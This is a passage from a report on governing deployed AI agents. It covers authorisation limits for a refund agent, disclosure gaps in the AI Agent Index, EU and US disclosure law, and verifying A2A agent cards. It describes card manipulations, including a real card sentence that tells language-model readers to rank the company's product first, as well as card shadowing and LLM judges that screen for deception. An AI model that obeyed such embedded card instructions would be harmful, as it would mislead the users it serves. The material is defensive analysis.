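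Suppose it does this for three months and the agent's draft matches the employee's decision on 432 of 450 claims, or 96%. Of the 18 mistakes, 7 would have refused or underpaid a valid claim and 11 would have paid an undeserved one. The table compares the cost of those 11 payments with the staff time that a higher limit would save, assuming six minutes per claim at €30 an hour.

| Size of claim | Claims in three months | Undeserved refunds | Cost per month | Staff time saved per month |
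|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over €100, up to €200 | 270 | 3, totalling €450 | €150 | 9 hours, worth €270 |
| Over €200, up to €500 | 180 | 8, totalling €2,630 | About €880 | 6 hours, worth €180 |

A €500 limit would cost the shop about €1,030 a month in undeserved refunds and save it only €450 in staff time, while a €200 limit would save slightly more than it costs. The finance manager therefore approves €200 and refuses €500. A manager who saw only the 96% might well have approved the request. The Forum also wants such decisions to consider an agent's value and operating costs as well as its safety, though it gives no worked example.

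Three undeserved refunds are too few for a precise estimate, and dishonest customers may claim more once they discover the new limit. So the shop keeps its cap of €2,000 a day, which matters more now that each fraudulent claim can cost twice as much. The World Economic Forum's white paper also suggests controls that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when they detect an anomaly. For example, the payment service could lower the limit back to €100 if the number of claims just under €200 suddenly rose.

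After the decision, the shop changes the limit in sections C and D, adds the evidence to E, logs the change in F and records the approvals in G. The provider's agent card stays the same because the agent's abilities haven't changed. If the provider instead released version 3.3, it would have to update the card, and even with the limit still at €200, the shop would have to consider whether its authorisation still held.

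### When one agent calls another

Under a World Economic Forum rule, when one agent passes work to another, the second may use only the permissions that both agents have.

Suppose the shop adds a reception agent that reads incoming email and passes each message to a specialist agent. The reception agent may read orders and send emails but may not make payments. When it calls the refund agent, the refund agent can't make payments either. Without this rule, a fraudster who manipulated the reception agent could use it to get money from the refund agent.

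The rule also blocks legitimate refunds. To allow them, the shop would have to authorise the reception agent to make payments, which would expand the authority the rule is meant to limit. It would be better to separate permission to request a refund from permission to grant one, a distinction the playbook doesn't draw. The reception agent could then request a refund as a customer does, without access to the shop's payment service.

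For authorisation, the Forum also treats agents that work together as a single system, with a specification for each component. The shop could therefore write one ACAP for both agents, but the playbook doesn't explain how the intersection rule would then apply. It also doesn't resolve conflicts between different companies' agents. If a customer's shopping assistant contacts the refund agent, different organisations have set the two agents' limits, and the Forum describes this only as an emerging challenge.

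Agents can also conflict without exceeding their permissions. IMDA, the Singapore regulator, gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. A customer promised a refund above that amount would not receive it.

### Is an agent like a new employee?

Both Forum documents compare adopting an agent to hiring an employee. In the white paper, the World Economic Forum recommends the same rigour for both and suggests that agents, like people, should earn permissions by performing well. The promotion gates work much like a probation period. A sensible shop wouldn't give a new employee unlimited access to its payment service on the first day.

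In its playbook, the World Economic Forum calls the comparison between agents and employees "a structural comparison only". An agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect. Duet (2026), who works at the Forum and contributed to the playbook, writes in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* that an employee brings judgement, caution and "skin in the game", while an agent has none of these by default. Duet concludes that the organisation has to supply them through governance and oversight.

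Her examples are two agents from the startup Andon Labs: Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm, and Luna, which runs a shop in San Francisco. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match its menu, and Luna struggled to set prices that suited demand. Duet attributes these failures partly to unclear boundaries and the lack of an authorisation system. This explanation is only partly convincing, because a café manager needs permission to order supplies, and Mona used that permission badly. A spending limit would have limited the cost of Mona's mistake, but the tests in section E of an ACAP would have been more likely to reveal the problem than the permissions in section C. Andon Labs was also testing what agents do without human oversight, so its experiments don't show how well an ACAP works.

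The comparison with an employee is most misleading about trust. An employee who has handled small refunds well for six months will probably be more careful with a €500 claim, because they know more is at stake. The shop can't assume the same of an agent. A provider can also replace the agent's model overnight, whereas an employee remains the same person. Two employees are unlikely to misread the returns deadline in the same way, but several agents may run on one model, and the Forum warns that a single flaw in it could affect all of them at once.

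Human supervision is another weak point. The Forum acknowledges that people lose concentration, tend to trust automated systems too much and may not have the expertise to judge an agent's reasoning. An agent can also act faster than anyone can review its work. Even an approval given at a glance will look like human oversight in the log.

The Forum suggests rotating the people who approve actions, setting time limits for escalated cases and holding regular exercises with cases whose correct answers are known. For example, the shop could mix 20 test claims it knows are invalid into each month's work. If the employee approves five of them, the checkpoint is much weaker than it appears in the ACAP. IMDA recommends tracking how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to decide, since very quick approvals can be a sign of fatigue.

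The shop should also send fewer cases to human reviewers. The Forum recommends concentrating human review on consequential events and accepts that ordinary software can act as a checkpoint. The daily cap is a good example because it works equally well no matter how many claims come in.

### Singapore's framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which it updated in May and June 2026, covers many of the same topics. It has four parts: assessing and limiting the risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It cites the Forum's white paper when distinguishing an agent's autonomy from the range of actions it can take.

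IMDA is more specific than the white paper about what makes an agent risky. It separates factors that increase the harm from a failure, such as access to sensitive data and irreversible actions, from factors that make a failure more likely, such as complex tasks and exposure to outside systems. It also lists using an outside provider's agent, such as the refund agent, as a separate risk factor, because the adopter may not be able to see fully how that agent works.

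IMDA suggests that employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Like the Forum, it generally prefers controls built into the system to instructions in a prompt, and it would require a person to approve actions such as payments above a set amount. It also pays more attention than the Forum to the people the agent deals with. The shop's customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it is allowed to decide and which person to contact if they disagree with it.

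A company could use IMDA's list of risk factors to decide how cautious to be and then record the decision in an ACAP. IMDA doesn't offer a standard form like the ACAP, or numerical thresholds for risk.

### Evidence from organisations

No organisation appears to have published an account of using the ACAP, and there is no evidence yet that it prevents failures. The World Economic Forum describes the ACAP as an early contribution. On the page for its *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities* initiative, the Forum presents the playbook as a practical roadmap but names no adopter, pilot or result. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the white paper's four pillars either.

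IMDA revised Singapore's framework after feedback from more than 60 companies and included case studies from organisations that use agents. In one of these, Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as changes to security settings.

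Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study doesn't include the agent's error rate, so a reader can't tell whether the company chose the right level of supervision for each kind of task. Still, the method would suit the refund agent well, because it sets supervision separately for each kind.

GovTech's introduction of coding agents most closely matches the Forum's gradual widening of authority. In October 2025 it gave two agents to its own employees, limited them to lower-risk systems and blocked connections to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to other software. It used this phase to fix network problems and prepare central logging and a list of approved connections. It is now starting to extend access to other government agencies, with contractors to follow. GovTech also found that constant approval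 requests strained staff, so it allowed some commands to run in a sandbox without approval each time.

The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, uses five levels of agency to decide how much review an agent needs. Agents at the lowest levels go through a quick process, while those at the highest need a technical system that enforces policy as they run. MSD is still building that system and won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until it is in place.

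These accounts are useful because they describe working arrangements in real organisations. But the organisations are describing their own practices, and IMDA selected the cases as illustrations. None of the accounts compares agents that went through such a process with similar agents that didn't. They also don't report how often a review stopped an unsafe agent from going live, which would be one of the most useful figures for an organisation deciding whether seven sections of paperwork are worth the effort.

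## What do developers disclose, and what must they disclose?

The shop can ask the refund agent's provider for all ten items in a capability declaration, but the provider is mostly free to refuse. The EU's AI Act and new state laws in California, New York and Illinois require some disclosure about AI, but none requires an agent card for an agent like this one. Buyers therefore depend largely on what developers choose to publish. The AI Agent Index provides the best evidence of what they publish.

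### How researchers compiled the Index

Staufer and colleagues released the second edition of the Index in February 2026 and published it that June in the proceedings of ACM FAccT, a peer-reviewed conference. It describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and then screened them. To be included, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act through tools and handle a variety of tasks. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that needed little setup. The agent or its developer had to be prominent too, for example with at least 10,000 searches for the agent or a company value of at least $1 billion.

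The refund agent wouldn't qualify for the Index because it does only one job. Casper and colleagues found that many customer service systems didn't meet the first edition's criteria. The Index is therefore good evidence about well-known products, but weak evidence about a small software company that sells agents to shops.

Seven of the researchers filled in the entries. Each took certain fields for all 30 agents, so the same person judged, say, every agent's safety testing. They read websites, documentation, papers and company policies, and sometimes opened an account to look at a product. They didn't test any agent's behaviour. If a company wrote that its agent asks for approval before paying, they recorded the statement without checking it.

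As in the first edition, companies could correct the drafts. Only 23% replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

### Where the gaps are

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The gaps are concentrated in safety, where 135 of the 240 fields (eight for each agent) were empty, or 56%, compared with about 8% of the other fields.

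Business platforms were missing safety information in 66% of fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. This is a problem for the shop, since what it is buying is probably closest to a business platform. Individual products differed even more. Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had it in only one.

The total slightly overstates how much developers leave out, because one of the eight fields records known incidents and reported vulnerabilities. Only eight agents had any, so up to 22 of the 135 gaps could reflect a clean record. Across the other seven fields, 54% of entries were empty.

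The figures on testing are the most worrying for a buyer. Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published capability benchmark results for nine agents, often without any safety results.

Published safety results often describe the underlying model rather than the agent. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and that only these four of the 13 had any published safety evaluation of the agent.

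The paper counts four agents with agent-specific cards, but one of its case studies says only two systems have a dedicated one, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The lower figure may include only documents devoted entirely to an agent. Claude Code's entry supports that reading, because it cites the Claude Opus 4.5 system card for safety evaluations as well as benchmarks. On either count, most of these well-known agents had no such card.

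The shop probably couldn't rely on A2A cards instead. Only six of the 30 agents supported the A2A protocol, all of them business platforms.

### One product, several levels of autonomy

Disclosed information can also mislead a buyer. Many products span several of Feng's levels. Staufer and colleagues rated ChatGPT Agent L2 to L4 and Perplexity's Comet browser L4 to L5, because Comet continues on its own after the user sends a request.

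HubSpot's Breeze Agents, which businesses configure for their own work, show why the range of levels matters. While an employee is setting up an agent, it works at L1 to L3. Once deployed, it can run at L5, starting automatically when a customer's record changes. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. A manager who tried the product during setup could easily conclude that it always asks for approval before acting.

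### What "none found" can show

The Index uses "none found" when the researchers found no public information, and "none" when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. An agent marked "none found" under third-party testing may still have been tested. The developer might have kept the results private, shared them only with customers, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two the researchers covered.

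A published statement about testing can reveal little. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security company, PacketLabs, carried out penetration testing (simulated attacks) on its Breeze agent, but it gives neither the method nor the results, so a buyer can't tell whether the agent passed.

HubSpot also lists compliance certifications such as SOC 2, a common standard for how companies protect data. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. A SOC 2 report would give the shop some reassurance that its customers' addresses are protected, but it wouldn't show how often the agent pays the wrong person.

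A "None found" entry is still useful to a buyer, who can't see private test results either. The buyer can ask the provider for the missing items, and a refusal is informative. But the Index can't support conclusions about how safe the agents are. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes basic safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging". The data support "lagging" but not "dangerously", because the researchers didn't measure whether agents with less documentation cause more harm.

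It is also hard to tell whether disclosure is improving. In the first edition, with data to the end of 2024, Casper and colleagues found public information about internal safety evaluations for five of 67 agents (7.5%) and about external ones for six (9%). A year later, internal safety results were public for five of 30 agents (17%). However, the change in the sample could explain the whole increase, because the second edition concentrated on prominent products, while more than a quarter of the agents in the first came from academic projects.

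Developers have published more since the Index closed. For example, Anthropic's 2026 study of autonomy reports how often people let Claude Code act without approval. Those figures are valuable information about use, but they aren't test results for a particular version. The Index's 2025 figures may not describe the same companies' products today, so a buyer should look for the current card.

### What the EU requires

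The AI Act attaches its main documentation duties to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so two agents built on the same model can have very different obligations. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Handling refunds isn't on the list, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk.

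That could change if the shop also used the agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, because the agent would then be judging their creditworthiness. Under Article 25 of the Act, a business that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. The shop would have to produce the documentation itself, even though it didn't build the agent.

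A high-risk system needs two main documents. One is the technical documentation, which is mainly for regulators and is covered in the European Commission's *Article 11*. The Act's list of what it must contain, reprinted in DATUREX's *Annex IV*, includes the system's purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier versions, and, especially relevant to agents, how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems.

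The other document is the instructions for use, which go to the business deploying the system. These are the closest thing in the Act to a capability declaration. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must cover:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the intended purpose
- the accuracy the provider measured, the metrics it used, and known circumstances that could change the result
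- risks from normal use and foreseeable misuse
- measures for human oversight
- maintenance, software updates and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs

The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". A provider that wrote only "handles refunds accurately" would fall short. But the article doesn't mention memory, or whether a spending limit is set in the agent's own instructions or in the payment service. A provider could reasonably treat both as "characteristics" of the system, but it could also overlook them, because legislators wrote the article's list of required information for AI systems in general.

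For most high-risk uses, nobody outside the company has to check either document before the system goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including employment, education and credit. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* explains that the provider examines its own technical documentation and decides whether the system complies. An independent assessor, called a notified body, can be required for the eighth area, biometrics, and outside assessment is also possible for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Regulators can investigate later, but a buyer can't assume that anyone independent has read the instructions.

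A provider can also conclude that a system with a listed use isn't high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must then write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and regulators can ask to see the assessment.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the requirements until its design changes significantly. Providers often replace an agent's model, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

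Two other parts of the Act do apply. Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have had to document them and give information to businesses that build on them. The refund agent's provider is entitled to that information, but the shop has no such right and gets it only if the provider passes it on.

The other part affects the refund agent directly. Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission. A customer who writes in about a vase should therefore learn that an agent is replying. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents, and business platforms generally left disclosure to the businesses using them. The Article 50 duty does not require providers to tell the customer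 how well the agent works.

### What American states require

The three American state laws apply to companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires these companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A framework describes how a company manages severe risks across its models, so it documents the developer.

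SB 53 also requires a report on each new frontier model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer can put this information in a system card. But a new agent built on an existing model doesn't seem to need its own report, and an agent could pay thousands of undeserved refunds without causing harm close to what the law counts as catastrophic.

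New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports that the act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time, but it also requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that it is the first state law to require such audits. The audits examine how a developer manages catastrophic risks, so an auditor has no reason to check, for example, the success rate on a refund agent's card.

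The table compares the laws.

| Law | What the disclosure describes | Outside check | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The individual system, which can be an agent | Not for most listed uses | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model | No routine check before release | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Only the fact that a person is dealing with AI | No routine check before release | August 2026 |
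| California's SB 53 | The developer's framework and each new frontier model | No compulsory audit | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's framework | No compulsory audit | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer's framework | Annual audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

The refund agent's provider is a small company using someone else's model, so the three state laws almost certainly don't apply to it. They might apply to the company that trained the model, but the shop would learn little from that company's framework about how the finished agent handles a claim.

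### Official standards

A law can leave the details of a document to a technical standard. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirement that the standard covers. A standard for documenting agents would therefore be very attractive to providers, who could follow a template instead of paying lawyers to interpret what the Act means by "concise, complete, correct and clear".

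Work on the European standards is well behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and the others were still in development. The published standard covers how a company runs its processes and doesn't give buyers a form for comparing agents.

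In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work covered how to secure agents, how to make them work together, and how to identify and authorise them. In 2025, NIST had also proposed a standard for documenting datasets and models. These projects could eventually supply parts of an agent card, such as a reliable identity or a description of the model, but neither is a standard for describing a whole agent's abilities and failures.

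### Should agent cards be compulsory?

Staufer and colleagues say their results suggest that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that "structured requirements may be needed". Most companies in the Index are large and well funded, so cost alone is unlikely to explain why 25 of the 30 agents had no published safety results.

Competition is a more likely explanation. Suppose the refund agent's provider discloses that its agent often accepts edited photographs, while a rival with the same problem doesn't mention photographs. A shop comparing the two might well buy from the rival. Providers would have good reason to disclose if shops assumed the worst about silent providers, but a shop can only notice an omission if it knows what to ask. If every provider had to answer the same question, the honest one would no longer be at a disadvantage.

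One good argument against a compulsory card is that nobody yet knows exactly what should be on it. When Staufer and colleagues revised the Index after one year, they kept only nine fields unchanged, added 16, reworked 16 and deleted eight. If a legislature had made the first list compulsory, companies would now be filling in fields that the researchers have dropped.

The cost could also be high, especially for small providers. The European Union acknowledges in the Omnibus that delays in standards and national preparations made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". It also dropped plans for a compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems after their release, and asked the Commission to publish a voluntary one by September 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that even these changes are more cosmetic than real, because they delay excessive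 demands on high-risk systems instead of removing them. The delay is evidence that a legal duty is hard to meet without supporting standards. It is weaker evidence against a one-page declaration, which would take far less work than meeting all the Act's requirements.

It can also be unclear who should write a compulsory card. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent made with a business platform is a joint product. The platform can't foresee how every customer will use it, and the customer can't inspect the model. If the law required one side to write the whole card, HubSpot would have to guess at its customers' permissions and data, or the customer would have to describe tests it had never seen. Any duty would have to cover each side's part separately, as the World Economic Forum's ACAP does.

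A company can comply with a disclosure rule and still tell buyers very little. It might write "we carry out regular testing" in the field for test results, much as HubSpot reports a penetration test without its outcome. A rule that requires the number of test cases, the version tested and the failures would be harder to satisfy with such a vague statement.

The case for mandatory disclosure is therefore stronger for a few facts than for a complete card. The law could require providers to tell adopters which version they tested, how they tested it, where it failed and how the system enforces its limits, at least for agents that can spend money or make important decisions about people. Providers could choose their own format until a good standard exists. Article 13 already works roughly this way for high-risk systems, since it specifies what the instructions must contain but lets the provider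 choose the format.

Even without legislation, an adopter can write these requirements into its contract and refuse to buy without them, although a small shop has much less bargaining power than a bank. This is also a reason for a legal minimum, since the customers least able to demand information are often the least able to run their own tests.

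## Can anyone check that a card is authentic and not deceptive?

A provider's card may contain false information, and a fraudster may have copied or altered it. For example, a customer's shopping assistant might find a machine-readable A2A card for a shop's refund agent. A fraudster could have published that card to collect customers' order numbers and bank details.

Software can check almost instantly whether a card is in the right format. A digital signature can show that the shop issued the card and that nobody has changed it since, as long as the assistant can tell which key is the shop's. It is much harder to check whether the shop described its agent honestly, and a card can pass both of the other checks even if its description of the agent is false.

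### Is the file well formed?

A well-formed card has every required field, with the right type of content in each. Many publishers fail even this test. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), a report generated with AI from public data, describes a search of 22,341 internet hosts that found 65 cards. A program that follows the standard could read only ten of them. Some of the others had the wrong data structure in a required field, and some weren't at the standard address.

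Carelessness is probably not the main cause. A company that publishes a broken card gets no notice that it is broken. API Evangelist also found that the companies with the best practices for software interfaces were often the ones with faulty cards, because they had adopted A2A early. The format has since changed. For example, Ghumare explains that version 1.0 replaced an agent's single address with an ordered list, so a card from 2025 may no longer work.

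A publisher can find such mistakes with a tool like the A2A Inspector, which produces a validation report. A fraudster can use the same tool, so a well-formed card may still be fake.

### How a signature works

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key, which anyone can use to confirm that a signature was made with the matching private key.

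The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out how to sign a card:

1. The publisher's software puts the card in a standard form. It sorts the fields alphabetically, removes unnecessary spaces and leaves out the signatures field. Without this step, two programs could write the same card slightly differently and get different signatures.
2. It writes a short header that identifies the signing method and the key. The header can also include a web address for the public key.
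3. It computes the signature from the header and the card, using the private key.
4. It adds the header and the signature to the card.

The shopping assistant sets the signature aside, gets the public key, puts the rest of the card in the same standard form and checks that the signature matches. If someone has changed even one character, the check fails. This protects against shadowing, an attack Ghumare describes as copying a trusted card and changing only the address where the agent receives work.

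An encrypted web connection already protects a card on its way from the shop's website. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, points out that the signature adds protection because it stays with the card. The assistant can therefore still check a card that it saved last week or got from a registry.

The weak point is the public key. A fraudster could write a new card in the shop's name, sign it with their own key and link to the matching public key, and the signature would pass the check. The assistant needs to learn from another source which key belongs to the shop, and the specification lets it keep a store of trusted keys for this purpose. In Ghumare's account, the assistant first checks the signature and then separately decides whether to trust the organisation that owns the key.

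A signature can also stay valid after the facts on the card have changed. The A2A card has no expiry date, and the signature's standard header doesn't include one either. If the provider signs a card for version 3.2 of the refund agent and then releases version 3.3, the old card will still pass verification until the key expires or the provider revokes it.

### Signing is optional

Under the specification, publishers "may" sign their cards, and clients "should" verify at least one signature before trusting a card. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an unsigned card still conforms to the standard, even if it fails the recipient's own policy.

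In AG2's software, card signing and signature checking are both off by default. When checking is on, the software rejects every unsigned card, because otherwise an attacker could get around the check by deleting the signature. This also shuts out honest providers who haven't started signing. A developer who expects most cards to be unsigned therefore has a reason to leave checking off, which gives providers little reason to sign.

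A failed check doesn't prove fraud, because AG2 gives the same error for an altered card, an unknown key and a signing method that the client doesn't allow. An honest provider could cause the error by changing a setting on the card after signing it. The documentation still recommends stopping, since trying again won't fix a forgery or a mistake.

A valid signature doesn't show that the card is true. The provider could falsely write "never pays an undeserved refund", sign the card, and pass every check. But the signature makes it harder for the provider to deny making the claim, which could help the shop in a dispute.

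### A survey of public cards

In a November 2026 study, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million domains for A2A cards and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. Their validator checked that each file had all eight required fields, which seems to be a looser test than API Evangelist's. They didn't report how many cards had signatures.

The low number leaves researchers with few public cards to study, but it doesn't rule out wider use of A2A. The personal site veda.ng, which found no cards on 28 large consumer and business websites in August 2026, points out that companies can run A2A inside private networks, where a public search can't find it.

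Two people independently labelled each of the 310 cards benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of them, or 96.8%. That figure makes their agreement look stronger than it was, because most cards were plainly benign. At least one person flagged 33 cards as suspicious or malicious, and both flagged 23 of those. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussing them, the annotators settled on 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious ones and one malicious one.

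Guirao Aguilera and colleagues group card manipulations by whether they aim to get the agent chosen over its rivals, misrepresent what it can do, or hide the manipulation from a checker. They give an example from a real card, apparently the malicious one, which contained a sentence telling readers to put the company's own product at the top of their recommendations. A person would see this as ordinary advertising, but a language model might treat it as an instruction.

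The annotators judged only the wording of the cards and didn't run any of the agents, so a "benign" card can still be false. If the refund agent's provider calmly wrote that its agent detects edited photographs, the card would look benign even though the agent often accepts them. A "suspicious" card can also be true, because some agents really are the best at what they do. We therefore can't conclude that 9% of public agents are dishonest or that 91% are honest.

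### Can an AI model spot a deceptive card?

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD, a checker that validates a card's format and then applies fixed rules to find warning signs such as unsupported performance claims or disguised characters. A language model also judges whether the card is deceptive. This model has no tools or memory, which limits the damage a card can do by manipulating it.

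They tried nine models as the judge, first on the 310 real cards, counting the 28 suspicious and malicious ones as untrusted. They then took 60 of the benign cards and made ten altered copies of each, using a different kind of manipulation for each copy. The table shows both results. In the last column, a judge gets credit for a malicious card only if it calls the card malicious.

| Judge | Untrusted real cards flagged (of 28) | Benign real cards flagged (of 282) | Share of alarms that were right | Altered cards caught (of 600) |
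|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92% | 69% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 39% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 | 33% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 26% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 | 18% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 18% | 88% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 18% | 57% |

GPT-5.5's labels matched the human labels most closely. It flagged 25 of the 28 untrusted cards (89%) and 14 of the 282 benign ones (5%). Its precision was 64%, meaning that more than a third of the 39 cards it flagged were benign, because there were ten times as many benign cards as untrusted ones.

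Precision would fall further if deceptive cards were rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cards were deceptive. At the same rates, GPT-5.5 would flag 89 of them, along with 495 honest cards, so only 15% of the flagged cards would be deceptive. A person could review 584 cards, but a shopping assistant that automatically rejected them all would turn away hundreds of honest agents.

On the real cards, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made seven mistakes (five missed untrusted cards and two false alarms), compared with 17 for GPT-5.5. But it caught only 69% of the altered cards, while GPT-5.5 caught 97%. A company that tested judges on today's mostly harmless cards could choose one that misses many deliberate attacks.

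The judges differed just as much on a third set, which consisted of 260 deceptive cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch. GPT-5.5 caught 92.3% and Mistral Nemo only 25.8%. A provider's assurance that "an AI model screens every card" therefore means little unless the provider names the model and gives its results.

Even the best results may be optimistic. All the attacks came from the study's own list of ten kinds, so the results don't show how well a judge would handle a new kind. The study measured whether judges noticed the manipulation but didn't test how often the altered cards would have fooled a working agent.

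### Getting someone else to vouch for a claim

A judge that reads only the card can't detect a plausible lie, so someone has to compare its claims with the facts. An attestation is a signed statement by a named party that a claim is true. For example, a testing company might repeat the provider's test of the refund agent and sign a statement confirming the 94% success rate.

Several proposals put such statements in a format called a verifiable credential, developed by the web standards body W3C. An issuer signs a statement about the agent, the agent or its operator keeps it, and anyone who receives it can check the issuer's signature. The proposals differ in who signs, how a claim stops being valid and why anyone should trust the signer.

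In Grogan's version of AgentFacts, different authorities sign different parts of the description. His example is a financial analysis agent whose description is signed by its provider, by a compliance consultancy that checked its knowledge of regulations, and by a security company that checked its defences. Each signature includes the date, the sections it covers and how confident the signer is. Buyers decide which authorities they accept and how many signatures they need. Signing the parts separately is useful because a security company may know nothing about refunds, and its signature shouldn't lend credibility to the rest of the card.

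The NANDA index, proposed by Raskar and colleagues, separates an agent's address from claims about the agent. The index signs a short record showing where to find the agent's description, and credential issuers sign the description itself. Issuers can belong to "trust zones", such as an industry or a region, whose authorities can vouch for one another. A cautious buyer could insist on two independent audits.

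The sample description in that proposal, which is only an illustration, lists a translation agent with a certification level of "verified". Salesforce both supplies the agent and issues the certificate. A buyer who saw "verified" and didn't look up the issuer would mistake the provider's own claim for an independent one. The sample also gives a performance score of 4.8 without a scale.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what an issuer should check. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, an identity that its owner creates and controls with cryptographic keys. AgentDID records these identifiers on a blockchain. Before signing a credential, the issuer confirms who controls the agent. It checks the claimed underlying model by asking the agent for text and looking for that model's watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. It then calls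 each of the agent's claimed tools and runs standard benchmarks. For each benchmark, the credential records the version, the score and a link to the full report.

An agent that wants to check these credentials sends a random number, which the agent being checked must sign and return with them. This prevents an impostor from reusing an old response. The checker then confirms that each credential is about that agent, hasn't expired and comes from an issuer on the checker's own list. It can also give that agent a small task to see whether it is working at that moment.

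Xu and colleagues prove that a forger has almost no chance of fooling an honest checker, but the proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly, which is what the shop is least sure of. The watermark test also works only for models whose output contains a watermark.

| Scheme | Who signs | What they sign | How a claim ends | Who vouches for the signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A card signature | The card's publisher | The whole card | The key expires or the publisher revokes it | The reader's own store of trusted keys, or another source |
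| AgentFacts (Grogan) | Several specialist authorities | The sections each has checked | Separate time limits, plus a revocation status | Certificate authorities or a network of mutual trust |
| NANDA (Raskar and colleagues) | The index and credential issuers | The index signs the address record; issuers sign the description | Expiry dates and revocation lists | Authorities in a trust zone |
| AgentDID (Xu and colleagues) | Issuers that have tested the agent | Its model, tools, benchmark scores and compliance | Expiry dates; the paper describes no way to revoke a credential early | The checker's own list of issuers |

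Revocation matters because an agent can change before its credential expires. If the provider replaces the refund agent's model in October, a credential that lasts until March would be misleading for five months. An issuer can publish a list of withdrawn credentials, but the list only helps readers who check it. Grogan lets readers rely on saved signatures when they can't reach the authority. This keeps agents running during a network failure, but a reader could accept a claim the authority has already withdrawn.

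Raskar and colleagues also suggest credentials that last less than five minutes, so that an issuer can end a claim by not renewing it. Nobody can repeat the tests that often, so a fresh credential would show only that the issuer hadn't withdrawn its approval, and the shop would still need to know when the tests were run.

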